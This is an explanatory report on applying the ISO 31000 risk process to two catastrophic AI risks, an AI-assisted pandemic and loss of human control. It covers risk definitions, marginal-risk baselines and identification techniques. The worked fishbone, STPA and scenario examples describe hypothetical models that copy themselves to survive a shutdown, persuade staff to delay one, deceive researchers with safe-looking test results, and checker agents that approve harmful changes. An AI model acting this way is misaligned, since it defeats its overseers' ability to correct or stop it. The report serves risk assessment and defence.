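# Applying the ISO 31000 risk assessment process to catastrophic risks from advanced AI

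## The ISO 31000 process and its vocabulary

ISO 31000 is the general international standard for managing risk, published by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), a worldwide federation of national standards bodies. The current text, ISO's *Risk management* (2018), is sixteen pages long and suits organisations of any size in any industry, including hospitals, banks and companies that train AI models. Following it is voluntary. The text consists of guidelines, worded with "should", and ISO states on its website that organisations cannot be certified against them, although auditors may use them as a benchmark.

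The ISO 31000 guidelines describe a process in which an organisation decides what it wants to achieve and how much risk it will accept, identifies what might happen, estimates how likely and how serious each possibility is, and compares the results with the limits it set at the start. For house fires or loan defaults, the organisation can base its estimates on counts of past cases. Advanced AI has not yet caused a catastrophe, so there are no past cases to count. Developers still have to decide whether to release each more capable model, and legislators have to decide what to require of developers. Both decisions depend on some estimate of the risk, and without past cases it is hard to produce one or to know how far to trust it.

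This report concerns what *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) calls frontier AI, meaning general-purpose systems that can carry out a wide range of tasks, unlike a program that only reads X-rays or scores loan applications. Two kinds of catastrophe from such systems make good test cases because the evidence available to an assessor differs so much between them.

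One risk is a pandemic started with AI help, in which a person or group uses a model to get past some obstacle in making a pathogen, then releases it. Past natural pandemics, laboratory accidents and a few attempted biological attacks give the assessor a partial baseline for the risk that exists without the model. Researchers use the term "uplift" for the risk the model adds to that baseline.

The other is loss of human control over AI systems, in which the systems act against the wishes of the people responsible for them, and those people can no longer correct them or shut them down. This risk has no baseline, because no society has experienced it and it would not exist without AI systems.

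### The steps in order

Before considering any particular risk, the organisation completes three tasks. It defines the scope of the assessment, including the decision it has to make, the period and place covered, and anything excluded. It describes the context, including its own structure and culture as well as its legal, political and technological environment. It also sets risk criteria, which it will later use to judge whether a risk matters.

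The scope of an AI risk assessment can determine its conclusion. If a developer assesses only the release of one model over the next year, loss of control may look remote. If the scope also includes the more capable successors that the model will help to build, the developer has a much larger question to answer. No guideline obliges it to choose the wider scope.

ISO asks the organisation to set criteria for how much risk, and of what type, it may or may not take, but supplies no numerical limit itself. The organisation should also decide in advance how it will define and measure likelihood and consequences, determine the level of risk, and account for risks that combine or follow one another. It should consider time, consistent measurement, the kinds of uncertainty involved and its own capacity. Setting criteria early is meant to keep the assessor from changing them once the result is known.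 However, ISO also calls criteria "dynamic" and recommends reviewing them continually. This is sensible when the technology changes within months, but it also gives a company that has just exceeded its limit an opportunity to loosen it.

Risk assessment has three parts. In identification, the assessor finds and describes the risks. In analysis, the assessor tries to understand each risk, including its likelihood, its consequences and how well existing controls work. In evaluation, the assessor compares the analysis with the criteria. The organisation then decides whether to do nothing further, consider treatment, analyse the risk more, maintain the existing controls or reconsider its objectives.

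Treatment means doing something about the risk. ISO's list of options carries over to AI with one conspicuous misfit:

- avoiding the risk, for example by not training or not releasing the model;
- taking or increasing the risk to pursue an opportunity;
- removing the risk source, for example by keeping hazardous biology out of the training data;
- changing the likelihood, for example with a filter that blocks dangerous requests;
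- changing the consequences, for example by stockpiling protective equipment before any pandemic;
- sharing the risk through contracts or insurance;
- retaining it by informed decision.

Insurance can spread the cost of a contained accident, but it cannot cover human extinction, because no one would be left to pay or receive the money.

After treatment, the organisation judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable and, if not, treats it further. If no option changes the risk enough, ISO advises the organisation to record the risk and keep it under review. This provision gives a developer little justification for carrying on, since avoidance is one of the listed treatment options and a developer can always decline to release a model. A government worried about models that foreign companies build cannot avoid the risk that way, so it may have no option that changes the risk enough.

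Monitoring, review, record-keeping and consultation with the people the risk affects accompany all of these steps. ISO presents the steps in sequence but notes that they are iterative in practice. For example, a developer that discovers a new way round its filter goes back to the analysis.

### Terms

ISO 31000 defines eight terms, six of which matter for assessment. It also uses "level of risk" without defining it. The definition is in ISO's separate vocabulary, ISO 31073:2022, to which Ziosi and colleagues also refer their readers. The table applies all seven terms to the two catastrophes.

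| Term | Meaning | AI-assisted pandemic | Loss of human control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | The effect of uncertainty on objectives | Uncertainty about whether a model's help leads to an outbreak, where the objective is public health | Uncertainty about whether people can go on correcting AI systems, where the objective is to keep that ability |
| Risk source | Something that alone or with other things can give rise to risk | A model's skill in biology; a person who wants to cause mass harm | A model's skill in acting unsupervised; behaviour that departs from its developer's intentions |
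| Event | An occurrence or change of circumstances | Someone releases the pathogen | Operators order a shutdown and the systems keep running |
| Consequence | The outcome of an event affecting objectives | Illness, deaths, economic loss | Anything from costly disruption to extinction |
| Likelihood | The chance of something happening | The chance of a release within ten years, with the model and without it | The chance of such a failure within ten years |
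| Control | A measure that maintains or changes a risk | A filter on dangerous requests; checks on orders for synthetic DNA | Monitoring of what the systems do; limits on the computers they can reach |
| Level of risk | The size of a risk, as a combination of likelihood and consequence | Expected deaths per year that the model adds | Hard to put on one scale, because the worst outcomes have no agreed measure |

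Risk in ISO 31000 can be good as well as bad, since an "effect" is any deviation from the expected. An AI model's biological skill might help a vaccine laboratory as well as an attacker, and the assessment should include both. The standard also defines risk relative to somebody's objectives, normally the organisation's own, which is a serious problem when the people who would die are outside the organisation.

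An event can be something expected that fails to happen, such as a shutdown that does not take effect. It can also be a risk source for a further event. If someone steals a model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, the company's security team would treat the theft as the event, while someone assessing pandemic risk would treat it as a risk source for a later event, an outbreak. If the chance of theft is 10% and the chance of an outbreak given theft is 1 in 1,000, the chance of an outbreak by this route is 0.1 × 0.001, or 1 in 10,000. "The risk from theft" could mean either the 10% or the 1 in 10,000, so an assessor has to say which event a likelihood refers to.

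ISO deliberately defines likelihood broadly. An assessor may determine it "objectively or subjectively, qualitatively or quantitatively", and may express it in general words, as a probability or as a frequency over time. This is partly because English speakers tend to hear "probability" as a mathematical term, while many other languages have one word with a wider meaning. The process is usable for AI catastrophes only because the definition is this broad. If likelihood had to be an observed frequency, someone assessing loss of control would have to stop at the second step. Interpreting a judged probability that has no frequency behind it is a separate and harder problem.

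In a note to its definition of a control, ISO warns that controls "may not always exert the intended or assumed modifying effect". This warning deserves more prominence for AI, because an assessor who assumes that existing controls work will miss much of the risk. Users have repeatedly found wordings that get past model filters. In a loss-of-control scenario, a capable system might also disable or deceive the monitoring on which the assessor relies.

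### How large is catastrophic?

ISO 31000 has no category of catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is a risk of very large harm, and people set very different thresholds for how large the harm must be.

California sets a low threshold for catastrophic risk. The Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (2025), or SB 53, applies the term to a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. Fifty-one serious injuries are enough to meet the first threshold, although summaries often give it as 50 deaths. The incident must also involve particular conduct by the model, such as giving expert-level help in creating or releasing a biological weapon, or evading the control of its developer or user. Both test cases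 therefore fall under the law, even in versions that would do much less harm than an ordinary influenza season.

Forecasters have used far higher thresholds than the Californian statute does. In its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute defined a catastrophe as the death of at least 10% of humanity within five years, or about 800 million people in a world of about 8 billion.

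An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The philosopher Nick Bostrom brought the term into use in the early 2000s. The second part of this definition matters for AI because people could permanently lose control of their future without dying. If consequence were measured in deaths, that outcome would score zero. A scale of deaths suits the pandemic much better, although even a terrible outbreak is far less severe than one that leaves no survivors.

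A likelihood of "AI catastrophe" therefore cannot be interpreted until someone states the threshold. For the same cause and period, the likelihood cannot be higher at a higher threshold, since every event that kills 800 million people also kills more than 50. Two experts who estimate 20% and 1% may not disagree if the first is using California's threshold and the second means extinction.

### What ISO asks of identification and analysis

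Clause 6.4.2 of ISO 31000, on risk identification, lists eleven factors that the assessor should consider both individually and in relation to each other. Six describe the risk itself: its tangible and intangible sources, its causes and events, threats and opportunities, vulnerabilities and capabilities, the assets exposed, and the consequences and their impact on objectives. Three concern change: shifts in context, indicators of emerging risks, and time-related factors. The remaining two concern the assessor's own position, namely the limits and reliability of the available knowledge and the "biases, assumptions and beliefs of those involved".

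For a catastrophe without precedent, the factors about emerging risks and limited knowledge matter most. An assessor of loss of control has no past disasters to study and has to rely on weak indicators, such as a model behaving differently in tests when it has signs that someone is watching. The factor about beliefs also matters, because the same indicators may look unimpressive to a company whose business depends on releasing models and alarming to a researcher who has spent years warning about them.

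Under the clause, the organisation should also identify risks whether or not it controls their sources. A developer assessing the pandemic risk should therefore include attackers, rival models and suppliers of laboratory equipment, even though it controls none of them.

Analysis comes under clause 6.4.3, where ISO gives a shorter list of things to consider:

- how likely the events are, and how likely their consequences;
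- what kind of consequences would follow, and on what scale;
- how complex the situation is, and how closely its parts are connected;
- timing, and how quickly conditions may change;
- how well the controls already in place work;
- the sensitivity of the result, and the confidence it deserves.

The first item covers two likelihoods, such as the chance that someone releases a pathogen and the chance that the release then grows into a pandemic. Sensitivity is how much the result changes when one input changes. If doubling a guess about the number of would-be attackers doubles the final figure, readers of the assessment need to know that the figure depends on a guess. Under ISO 31000, the assessor should also document divergent opinions, biases, assumptions, exclusions and the limitations of the techniques, and report them to the decision-maker.

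The clause then covers the kind of event this report is about. ISO observes that "Highly uncertain events can be difficult to quantify", that this can be a problem when the consequences are severe, and that a combination of techniques generally gives more insight. The three-sentence passage names no techniques and doesn't explain what to do if one method gives a likelihood a thousand times higher than another, which is likely to happen when techniques are combined.

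A standard that has to serve hospitals and banks could hardly go into detail on unprecedented technology. Its general principles are still sound for this purpose. They call for the best available information, include future expectations in that information, and call for its limits to be addressed explicitly. The text doesn't require a record of past events or even a number, since analysis should include the level of risk only "where appropriate". This flexibility means that the standard constrains very little. One team could put the chance of an AI-assisted pandemic at 1 in 100 and another at 1 in 100,000, and both could have followed every clause. ISO 31000 can lead the two teams to show their assumptions in comparable places, but it provides no way to judge which estimate is more credible.

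### The companion standards and the coming revision

The risk assessment techniques are in a separate standard, IEC 31010, *Risk management* (2019), which is the only entry in ISO 31000's bibliography. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) prepared it with ISO's risk committee. It describes 42 techniques or families of techniques, compares their uses and limitations, and matches them to the steps of the ISO 31000 process.

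Many risk assessment techniques could be applied to AI. In the Delphi technique, experts give their judgements separately over several rounds and see a summary of the group's answers between rounds. Scenario analysis explores how the future might unfold. A fault tree works backwards from a failure to the combinations of causes that could produce it, while an event tree works forwards from a starting event to its possible outcomes. A bow tie diagram puts the event in the middle, with causes and preventive controls on one side and consequences on the other. Monte Carlo simulation draws uncertain inputs at random many thousands of times to show the spread of results.

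IEC notes that most of the techniques originated in the technical domain, so assessors should be a little careful when applying them to AI. A fault tree works well for a pump because engineers can list the pump's parts and look up how often each one fails. Nobody has a similar list of parts and failure rates for a large AI model. A fault tree can still organise an argument about how control might fail, but its numbers will mostly be judgements.

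ISO/IEC 23894:2023 adapts the process to AI. It follows the structure of ISO 31000 and adds guidance on AI-related objectives, risk sources and the stages of an AI system's life cycle. Ziosi and colleagues place it among the standards that primarily address narrow AI and were largely developed before general-purpose systems emerged. At the first step of the process, the maker of a loan-scoring program can state its intended use, list its inputs and think through most of the ways it could fail. The uses of a general-purpose model are too open-ended to list, and the developer may not know the dangerous ones at release. ISO/IEC 23894 therefore helps organize the work of risk assessment, but it is less help in assessing either of the catastrophes considered here.

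A dedicated working group in ISO's risk committee is now revising the parent standard. ISO confirmed the 2018 edition in October 2023 and marked it for revision a year later. A committee draft of the third edition, ISO/CD 31000, went out for comment on 7 January 2026. The comment period closed on 1 March, which is the latest stage listed on ISO's project page. The next stage is a draft international standard, which needs approval from at least 75% of the national bodies that vote. ISO (2026) listed the drafts it had sent to such a vote in July, and ISO 31000 was not among them. Until a new edition appears, the 2018 text remains current, including its 31 words on highly uncertain events.

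## Whose objectives are at risk

Nearly all the people who would die in an AI-assisted pandemic are strangers to the developer whose model helped to start it. In an assessment under ISO 31000, their deaths count only as far as the developer has made their safety one of its aims. The objection that follows from this has three steps:

1. ISO defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, normally those of the organisation doing the assessment.
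2. A developer's objectives, such as revenue and technical leadership, contain only a small part of the harm that a catastrophe would do.
3. A developer can therefore carry out the whole process correctly and still rate a catastrophe as tolerable.

ISO describes ISO 31000 as guidelines on "managing risk faced by organizations". *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) sets aside the ISO definition of risk, partly because the risk from advanced AI extends beyond the developer to society at large.

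The second premise is easiest to see in a firm whose only objective is to make money. Suppose it is worth $100 billion. Its owners cannot lose more than they have invested, so $100 billion is the largest loss it can record. A lawsuit that bankrupts the firm, a pandemic that kills 10 million people and then bankrupts it, and human extinction would each cost it the same $100 billion.

Suppose a safeguard costing $200 million would remove a 1 in 1,000 chance of that pandemic. The firm turns it down because it expects to save only $100 million (0.001 × $100 billion), half the safeguard's cost. Someone counting lives would expect the safeguard to prevent 10,000 deaths (0.001 × 10 million), at $20,000 each. Rich countries routinely spend far more than that to prevent a death.

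Ziosi and colleagues describe an established technique called "risk bearing capacity", the amount of risk an organisation can take without endangering its stability or long-term goals. A firm that based its criteria only on this measure would have the same blind spot, because it would have no way to rank outcomes worse than its own bankruptcy.

### Two replies

ISO 31000 does not limit objectives to profit. ISO asks organisations to consider their obligations and the views of stakeholders when they set risk criteria, and its AI guidance, ISO/IEC 23894, lists affected communities and society at large among those stakeholders. A developer that adopts public safety as an objective has to count all 10 million deaths. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has adopted a similar objective. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) states that the company aims for the benefits of its models to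 exceed their costs "from the perspective of the world at large".

This reply shows that a developer can use the process responsibly. But a developer can still follow the process and ignore most of the harm, which was the objection. It can consider the public's views and then overrule them. It may not even know what those views are, since methods for systematically involving affected people remain limited or little used, according to Ziosi and colleagues.

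The other reply is to have a different organization assess the risk. A health ministry can also follow ISO 31000, and its objectives already include protecting the lives of the people it serves. ISO's risk committee also has a working group on "societal risk management". Touzet and colleagues outline one possible division of labour, in which developers model the risks, independent experts audit the models, and regulators compare the results with limits on what society will tolerate.

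Having governments set the limit on risk is the stronger reply, because the companies selling the product would no longer set it. But a national government answers to its own citizens, and it might accept a risk to people in other countries to stay ahead of a rival. An international body could consider all of humanity, but no worldwide body has the authority to stop a company from releasing a model.

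### Defining risk by harm to people

ISO and the IEC already have another definition of risk, which does not refer to an organisation or its objectives. ISO/IEC Guide 51, written for people who draft safety standards, defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. Harm means injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. Under this definition, the severity of 10 million deaths does not depend on how much the developer is worth.

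Ziosi and colleagues keep ISO 31000's sequence of steps but prioritize Guide 51 for their content. They therefore drop treatment options that do not themselves reduce harm, such as passing a risk to an insurer or accepting it.

European standard-setters made a similar choice. The European Union's AI Act (2024) defines risk by the probability and severity of harm, and the EU asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for standards to support it. *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a 2024 brief from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, warned that existing international work tends to protect the objectives of organisations using AI, and described "fundamental differences" between this and protecting individuals from AI systems.

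The resulting draft, *AI Risk Management*, went to the national standards bodies for comment in May 2026. Its scope is nearly the opposite of ISO's, because it "is not intended for managing risk faced by organizations". It takes its definition of risk from Guide 51 but changes the definition of harm, adding interference with fundamental rights and treating damage to property or the environment as harm only where it can lead to injury or to such interference.

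The draft does less about who decides how much risk is acceptable. It defines acceptable risk by "the current values of society", but it lets each provider set its own criteria and contains no limits. Its scope is also narrower than its title suggests, because the Commission's request covers systems that the AI Act classes as high-risk and excludes the Act's obligations for general-purpose models. The standards should still apply when someone builds such a model into a high-risk system.

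Guide 51 fits the pandemic better than it fits loss of control. If people permanently lost the ability to correct AI systems but nobody was hurt, an assessor using Guide 51 might find no harm to record, while one using ISO 31000 could name that ability as an objective and treat its loss as a consequence. ISO 31000's broader definition is useful here if someone chooses the right objective.

### Objectives, values and who chooses them

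Terje Aven, a risk researcher at the University of Stavanger, thinks risk should not be defined in terms of objectives. In *A holistic framework for conceptualising and describing risk* (2010), he asked about the ISO definition, "what if objectives are not defined? Then we have no risk?" An offshore oil platform can explode whether or not its operator has written down any objectives. Aven also found the ISO wording too imprecise and expected experts to interpret it in many different ways.

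In *On how to understand and express enterprise risk*, Aven and Aven (2011) added a practical concern, using a large oil company as an example. They argued that managers who define risk by objectives may focus on meeting "more or less arbitrary objectives" instead of finding the best overall solution. An AI developer that defines risk this way, and whose stated objective is to release its next model by June, could treat a safety test that delays the release as a source of risk.

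One definition that Aven favours describes risk as the uncertainty about, and severity of, an activity's consequences "with respect to something that humans value". This covers consequences for people outside the organisation, and loss of control even if nobody is injured. Aven acknowledges that the ISO definition can be read in nearly the same way, with consequences considered in relation to objectives. The difference between the definitions matters most when an organisation's objectives leave out things that other people value, as an AI developer's may.

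Under Aven's wording, someone must still decide which human values count. In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2024) argue that a narrow group has made that decision for the study of existential risk. They trace the field's main definitions to what they call the techno-utopian approach, which combines three views. Transhumanists see value in moving beyond present human biology. Total utilitarians want the greatest possible sum of well-being, including that of people who do not yet exist. Strong longtermists hold that effects on the far future should often decide what we do now.

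Cremer and Kemp criticise a definition under which humanity suffers an existential catastrophe if it never reaches technological maturity. A billion years of sustainable and equitable life without major technological progress would then fall into the same category as extinction in a nuclear war, and they doubt that many people would agree. They cite a survey in which 23.6% of philosophers identified with consequentialism, which includes utilitarianism, and point out that most of the existential risk field works in Oxford, Cambridge or the San Francisco Bay Area, with disproportionate support from very rich donors. They propose separating the study of how catastrophes happen from the ethics of extinction, and giving more people a say in which risks are worth taking.

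The argument is weaker against estimates of the pandemic risk. Cremer and Kemp accept that an unrepresentative view may still be correct, and that other moral theories also give reasons to care about extinction. Nobody has to be a utilitarian to want to know the chance that a pandemic will kill 800 million living people. Their criticism is stronger for loss of control, because some of the worst outcomes involve losing humanity's prospects, and people disagree about which prospects matter. An assessor can partly address this by reporting the chance of extinction separately from the chance of a survivable but worse future. Readers who reject the assessor's standard of "worse" can then still use the extinction figure.

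### One developer or all of them

Even a developer that counts every death may assess only the deaths that its own models might cause. Suppose ten developers each have an independent 1% chance per year of causing a catastrophe. The chance of at least one catastrophe in a year is 1 − 0.99^10, or about 9.6%. Over ten years, if the annual risks stay the same, the chance is about 63%.

If ten developers each truthfully reported a 1% risk of causing a catastrophe, and those risks were independent, a government responsible for everyone would face a total risk of 9.6%. To keep the total to 1%, it would have to limit each developer to about 0.1%.

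The total depends heavily on whether the developers' risks are independent. Developers use similar technology, so they may share the same undiscovered flaw. If that flaw defeats either all ten or none of them, the total is only 1%. At the other extreme, if no two could fail in the same year, the total is 10%. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) describes how AI systems that escape from different companies might exchange code and strategies, becoming harder to control than any one of them alone. In that case the 1% figures would be too low, because each developer estimated the risk only for its own models.

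### Marginal risk and the moving baseline

Developers often report marginal risk, the difference between the risk with their model and the risk in a chosen baseline. Williams and colleagues consider this generally sensible and easier than measuring total risk. For the pandemic it is useful because some risk would exist without the model. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) likewise recommends marginal risk where AI worsens an existing danger, but recommends that developers state the increase in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in heart attack deaths means far more deaths than a 5% rise in shark attack deaths.

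A model's marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds, depends on the baseline. A developer may compare its new model with human performance, the AI available in 2023, its own previous model or a competitor's. For loss of control, the choice of baseline almost entirely determines the result. All of the risk counts as added if the baseline is a world without AI, but one more system may seem to add very little if several rivals already have similar ones.

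Suppose that the yearly chance of a pandemic of a given size was 0.10% in 2023, and that each new model adds 0.02 percentage points to the risk left by earlier models. Also suppose that the developers have all agreed not to release a model that adds more than 0.05 points.

| Model | Added since the previous model | Added since 2023 | Total yearly chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.02 points | 0.02 points | 0.12% |
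| Second | 0.02 points | 0.04 points | 0.14% |
| Third | 0.02 points | 0.06 points | 0.16% |
| Tenth | 0.02 points | 0.20 points | 0.30% |

If the developers compare each model with the previous one, all ten pass and the total risk triples. If they keep the 2023 baseline, the third model fails. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* describes this pattern, in which each model appears safe while the cumulative risk becomes unacceptable. It also reviews developers' safety policies, which were inconsistent about which baseline they referred to.

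A small marginal risk may even be a sign that the total risk is already very high. In a discussion of the blog post *marginal risk is bs*, one commenter imagined developers who each have an 80% chance of building an AI powerful enough to kill everyone. The first such AI decides the outcome and has a 90% chance of being lethal. The chance of extinction is 72% with one developer, 86.4% with two, and 89.28% with three, so the third developer could say it adds less than three percentage points.

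Williams and colleagues found that at least six of the thirteen organisations with published safety frameworks in October 2025 referred, explicitly or implicitly, to comparisons with competitors. OpenAI's framework, for example, allowed it to relax its safeguards if a rival released a comparably dangerous system without similar protection. The conditions included not meaningfully increasing the overall risk of severe harm and keeping OpenAI's safeguards stronger than the rival's.

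The argument for such clauses is reasonable. If a would-be attacker can already use an unprotected model, an expensive filter on an equally capable one may prevent very little. But Williams and colleagues point out that this holds only if the attacker knows about the unprotected model, can switch to it easily and gains nothing from using both. The developer must also judge a competitor's capabilities and safeguards correctly, often without access to the relevant information.

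They compare the reasoning to the case of a worker who was employed at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two would have been enough to cause cancer. Each mine could argue that the worker would have become ill anyway, but some courts would hold all five liable. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* raises the related problem that if developers include the risk they expect from competitors in the baseline, each may act recklessly partly because it expects the others to.

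Anthropic's policy shows that considering the whole industry can also lead a developer to promise less. An earlier version committed the company to keeping the risk from its own models acceptable whatever its competitors did. In the July 2026 version, Anthropic argues that the risk across the whole industry is what matters to society, and that if a careful developer paused alone, the least careful ones would set the pace of development. It now recommends some stronger safeguards for the industry without committing to follow them alone.

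The same policy partly protects against a moving baseline. Anthropic defines one of its biological weapons thresholds by comparison with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. It also publishes regular risk reports, which Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* assess both overall and marginal risk. If a decision to proceed rests partly on marginal risk, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report. Anthropic could therefore release its next model even while reporting that the risk from the industry as a whole is unacceptably high.

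## Identifying risks that have never happened

After settling whose objectives count and which baseline to use, the assessor identifies what might go wrong. Old accident reports describe much of what might go wrong at a chemical plant, but for an AI catastrophe the assessor has to reason about what could happen. Any possibility missed at this stage will be left out of every later calculation.

### What the assessor has to write down

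Identification should produce a list of risk sources, events, controls and consequences. The assessor usually records them in a risk register, a table with one entry for each risk. Ziosi and colleagues recommend that the register also include the scope, assumptions and methods of the exercise and a history of changes. These details help a reader guess what is missing. For example, if every entry came from one afternoon's discussion among a company's security staff, the register probably has many entries about theft and hacking and few about economic dependence.

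Ziosi and colleagues reviewed the literature on each stage of risk management and listed the open problems, without proposing solutions. They sorted the problems into those where researchers lack a consensus, those where frontier AI conflicts with established risk management, and those where organisations have yet to apply methods that experts already accept. Three of the five problems they list under risk identification involve a conflict with established risk management, including how to identify events that have no precedent.

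They also found that many AI companies concentrate on what a model can do and how it tends to behave, and pay less systematic attention to affordances, meaning the tools, permissions and surroundings that allow a model to act. The same model presents different risks when it controls a company's servers than when it answers questions in a chat window, so a risk register that describes only the model omits some of these risks.

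Controls are also difficult to describe accurately. An engineer can usually say how often a pressure valve sticks, but many AI controls are recent, and some have no sustained record of use in real conditions. An accurate entry may have to state that nobody knows how well a control works.

### Incident databases and risk repositories

Several public databases collect cases in which AI systems have caused harm, including the AI Incident Database and the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). An assessor can use them to find weaknesses that might contribute to worse harm. For example, a case in which an AI agent deleted files against instructions would suggest a risk source for loss of control.

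Ziosi and colleagues give two reasons why an assessor cannot rely on these databases alone. Many of the databases depend on voluntary reports, so they may over-represent incidents that attract publicity and under-represent more probable or more serious ones. Past incidents also may not resemble future ones, especially when the technology and its uses are changing quickly. More complete reporting would solve only the first problem, because even a perfect database would contain no example of a permanent loss of human control, which has never happened.

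Risk repositories are more useful for unprecedented events because they collect risks that people have described, whether or not those risks have occurred. The AI Risk Repository is a large example. However, a repository contains only risks that someone has already written about. The number of mentions is also poor evidence of likelihood, since many papers may include a risk because researchers find it interesting or have copied it from one another.

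### Techniques for finding new risks

Engineers and risk managers have many methods for anticipating accidents. Koessler and Schuett (2023), in *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, reviewed them for companies that aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that matches or outperforms humans on a wide variety of cognitive tasks. They started with the IEC's catalogue of techniques, added others from finance, aviation, nuclear power and biological laboratories, and chose ten from a total of more than 100. They rejected techniques that covered only business losses or neglected rare extreme events, and most of those designed for hardware or routine human tasks.

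To build a **taxonomy**, the assessor collects the risks that people have already identified, chooses how to divide them into categories and looks for empty categories. Koessler and Schuett distinguish taxonomies, which are based on data, from typologies, which are based on concepts. They consider typologies more suitable for AI catastrophes, because there are no data on such catastrophes, and taxonomies more suitable for the risk sources.

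Researchers at Google DeepMind classified AI risk scenarios in a grid. The columns give technical reasons why an AI system might pursue the wrong goal, and the rows give ways this could lead to an existential catastrophe. Two of the six cells contained no scenario from the literature, and both concerned interactions between several systems that had learned unintended goals in training. An assessor can investigate whether the scenarios missing from an empty cell are impossible or have merely been neglected.

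**Fishbone analysis** works back from an outcome to its causes. The assessor writes the outcome at the head of a diagram shaped like a fish skeleton and makes each main bone a category of cause, such as equipment, people or management. For each category, the group asks "how might that occur?", then repeats the question for each answer until the answers are no longer useful.

**"What if" and guideword methods** prompt a group to consider departures from the plan. In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), the group applies words such as "no", "more" and "less" to each part of a process. Suppose a person has to approve an AI agent's most consequential actions. "No" suggests that the agent might act without asking. "More" suggests a less obvious problem, which is that a reviewer who gets 500 requests a day may approve them without reading them. The structured what-if technique (SWIFT) combines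 prompts like these with open questions, such as "What if the alert arrives an hour late?"

In **failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA)**, the assessor lists the ways each part of a system could fail, the causes and effects of each failure, and the existing controls. Assessors have no parts list for an AI model, but they can apply the method to the equipment and procedures around it. For example, an access log might omit an action, or an automatic alarm might go to an employee who has left.

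**System-theoretic process analysis (STPA)** looks for accidents that can happen even when every part works as its designers intended. Koessler and Schuett apply it to the training of a new and potentially dangerous model:

1. The assessor defines the system and the loss to prevent. Here the system includes the model, the hardware and software that train it, and the people involved. The loss is the model escaping human control.
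2. The assessor lists hazards, which are states of the system that could lead to the loss, such as the model copying itself or gaining internet access. Each hazard has a matching constraint, such as keeping the model off the internet.
3. The assessor draws the control structure, showing who or what can give commands and what information comes back. Researchers can stop the training, and tests during training tell them how the model is behaving.
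4. The assessor looks for unsafe control actions. Someone might fail to give a command, give it in the wrong circumstances or at the wrong time, or keep it in force for too long or too short a period.
5. The assessor asks why each unsafe action could happen. Researchers might leave the training running because the model has deceived them and its test results look safe.

In this example the off switch works, but nobody has a reason to press it. An assessor who used FMEA and looked only for broken parts could easily miss that.

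**Scenario analysis** works forward from present conditions. Assessors pick a few driving forces, such as the strength of competition between developers, and combine their possible values into different futures. Two forces with two values each give four scenarios. The assessors then write a story for each scenario and identify any new risks in it. The stories can also supply warning signs, because events that keep matching a dangerous scenario are a reason to reassess the risks.

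The table gives Koessler and Schuett's verdict on each technique.

| Technique | Verdict for AGI companies | Main reservation |
|---|---|---|
| Taxonomies and typologies | Strongly recommended | They take a lot of time and will probably omit some risks |
| Fishbone analysis | Recommended | It cannot represent feedback loops, and the group may choose the wrong categories |
| Scenario analysis | Recommended | There is little evidence that the scenarios come true |
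| STPA | Encouraged | It is slow to learn and apply, and has no standard procedure |
| HAZOP and FMEA | Left out | They may be too simple for causes that interact |
| "What if" analysis and SWIFT | Left out | They are similar to fishbone analysis |

Koessler and Schuett based these verdicts on reading and argument, and did not test the techniques on an AI system. They say the techniques will not be enough, and that companies should also test their models for dangerous capabilities and tendencies. They prefer fishbone analysis to SWIFT partly because it does not restrict a group to fixed guidewords. This freedom may be a disadvantage for events that nobody has experienced, because a list of prompts can make people consider something they would otherwise have skipped.

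Koessler and Schuett's reasons for leaving out HAZOP and FMEA have also weakened. They wrote that if companies began using one AI system to keep another in check, they should reconsider hardware techniques. Developers now use models to monitor other models, and a monitoring system has parts, procedures and failure modes that these techniques can examine.

### Loss of control, backwards and forwards

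An assessor applying fishbone analysis to loss of control might write "the systems keep running after operators order a shutdown" at the head of the diagram. Koessler and Schuett suggest three categories of cause for a similar event: the model's capabilities and tendencies, the researchers, and the testing process. Under "researchers", they ask whether the model could persuade someone not to shut it down, and under "testing process", whether there are moments when nobody is watching, such as a change of shift.

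Repeatedly asking why a failure might occur leads from technical causes to organisational ones. AI systems might keep running because copies exist on other computers, and the copies might exist because the model had internet access. The model might have had that access because its task required it, and a manager might have approved the task because the alternative was slower. The company can address this last cause without first solving a research problem.

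For a forward analysis, the assessor could choose two driving forces: how much essential work a company gives to AI agents, and how much pressure it faces from competitors. In the scenario where both are high, the company first lets agents maintain its software, then handle its security and check one another's work. The employees who used to do these jobs leave. Later, managers notice that the agents are ignoring some instructions. They could switch the agents off, but they decide to wait because the company would stop operating without them and competitors would take its customers.

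The fishbone diagram could not have included this outcome, because its head assumed that somebody had ordered a shutdown. The register needs entries from both exercises:

| Found by | Risk source | Event | Consequence | Control, and doubts about it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fishbone | A model with internet access that can copy itself | Copies keep running after a shutdown order | Operators cannot find or stop every copy | Network restrictions; nobody has tested them against a model looking for a way out |
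| Fishbone | A persuasive model; staff who trust it | An employee delays the shutdown at the model's request | The model has more time to act | Two people must be able to order a shutdown separately; the model may persuade both |
| Scenario | Dependence on agents for essential work | Managers see harmful behaviour and do not order a shutdown | The behaviour continues while people lose the skills to take over | Staff practise working without the agents; the company may cancel the practice to save money |
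| Scenario | Agents that check other agents' work | The checkers approve a harmful change | Staff learn of the change too late to reverse it | People inspect a sample; rare changes may fall outside the sample |

All four entries concern loss of control, but they need different treatment. Better containment would reduce the risk from escaped copies but not the risk from managers who are unwilling to stop a profitable system.

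### Probabilistic risk assessment for AI
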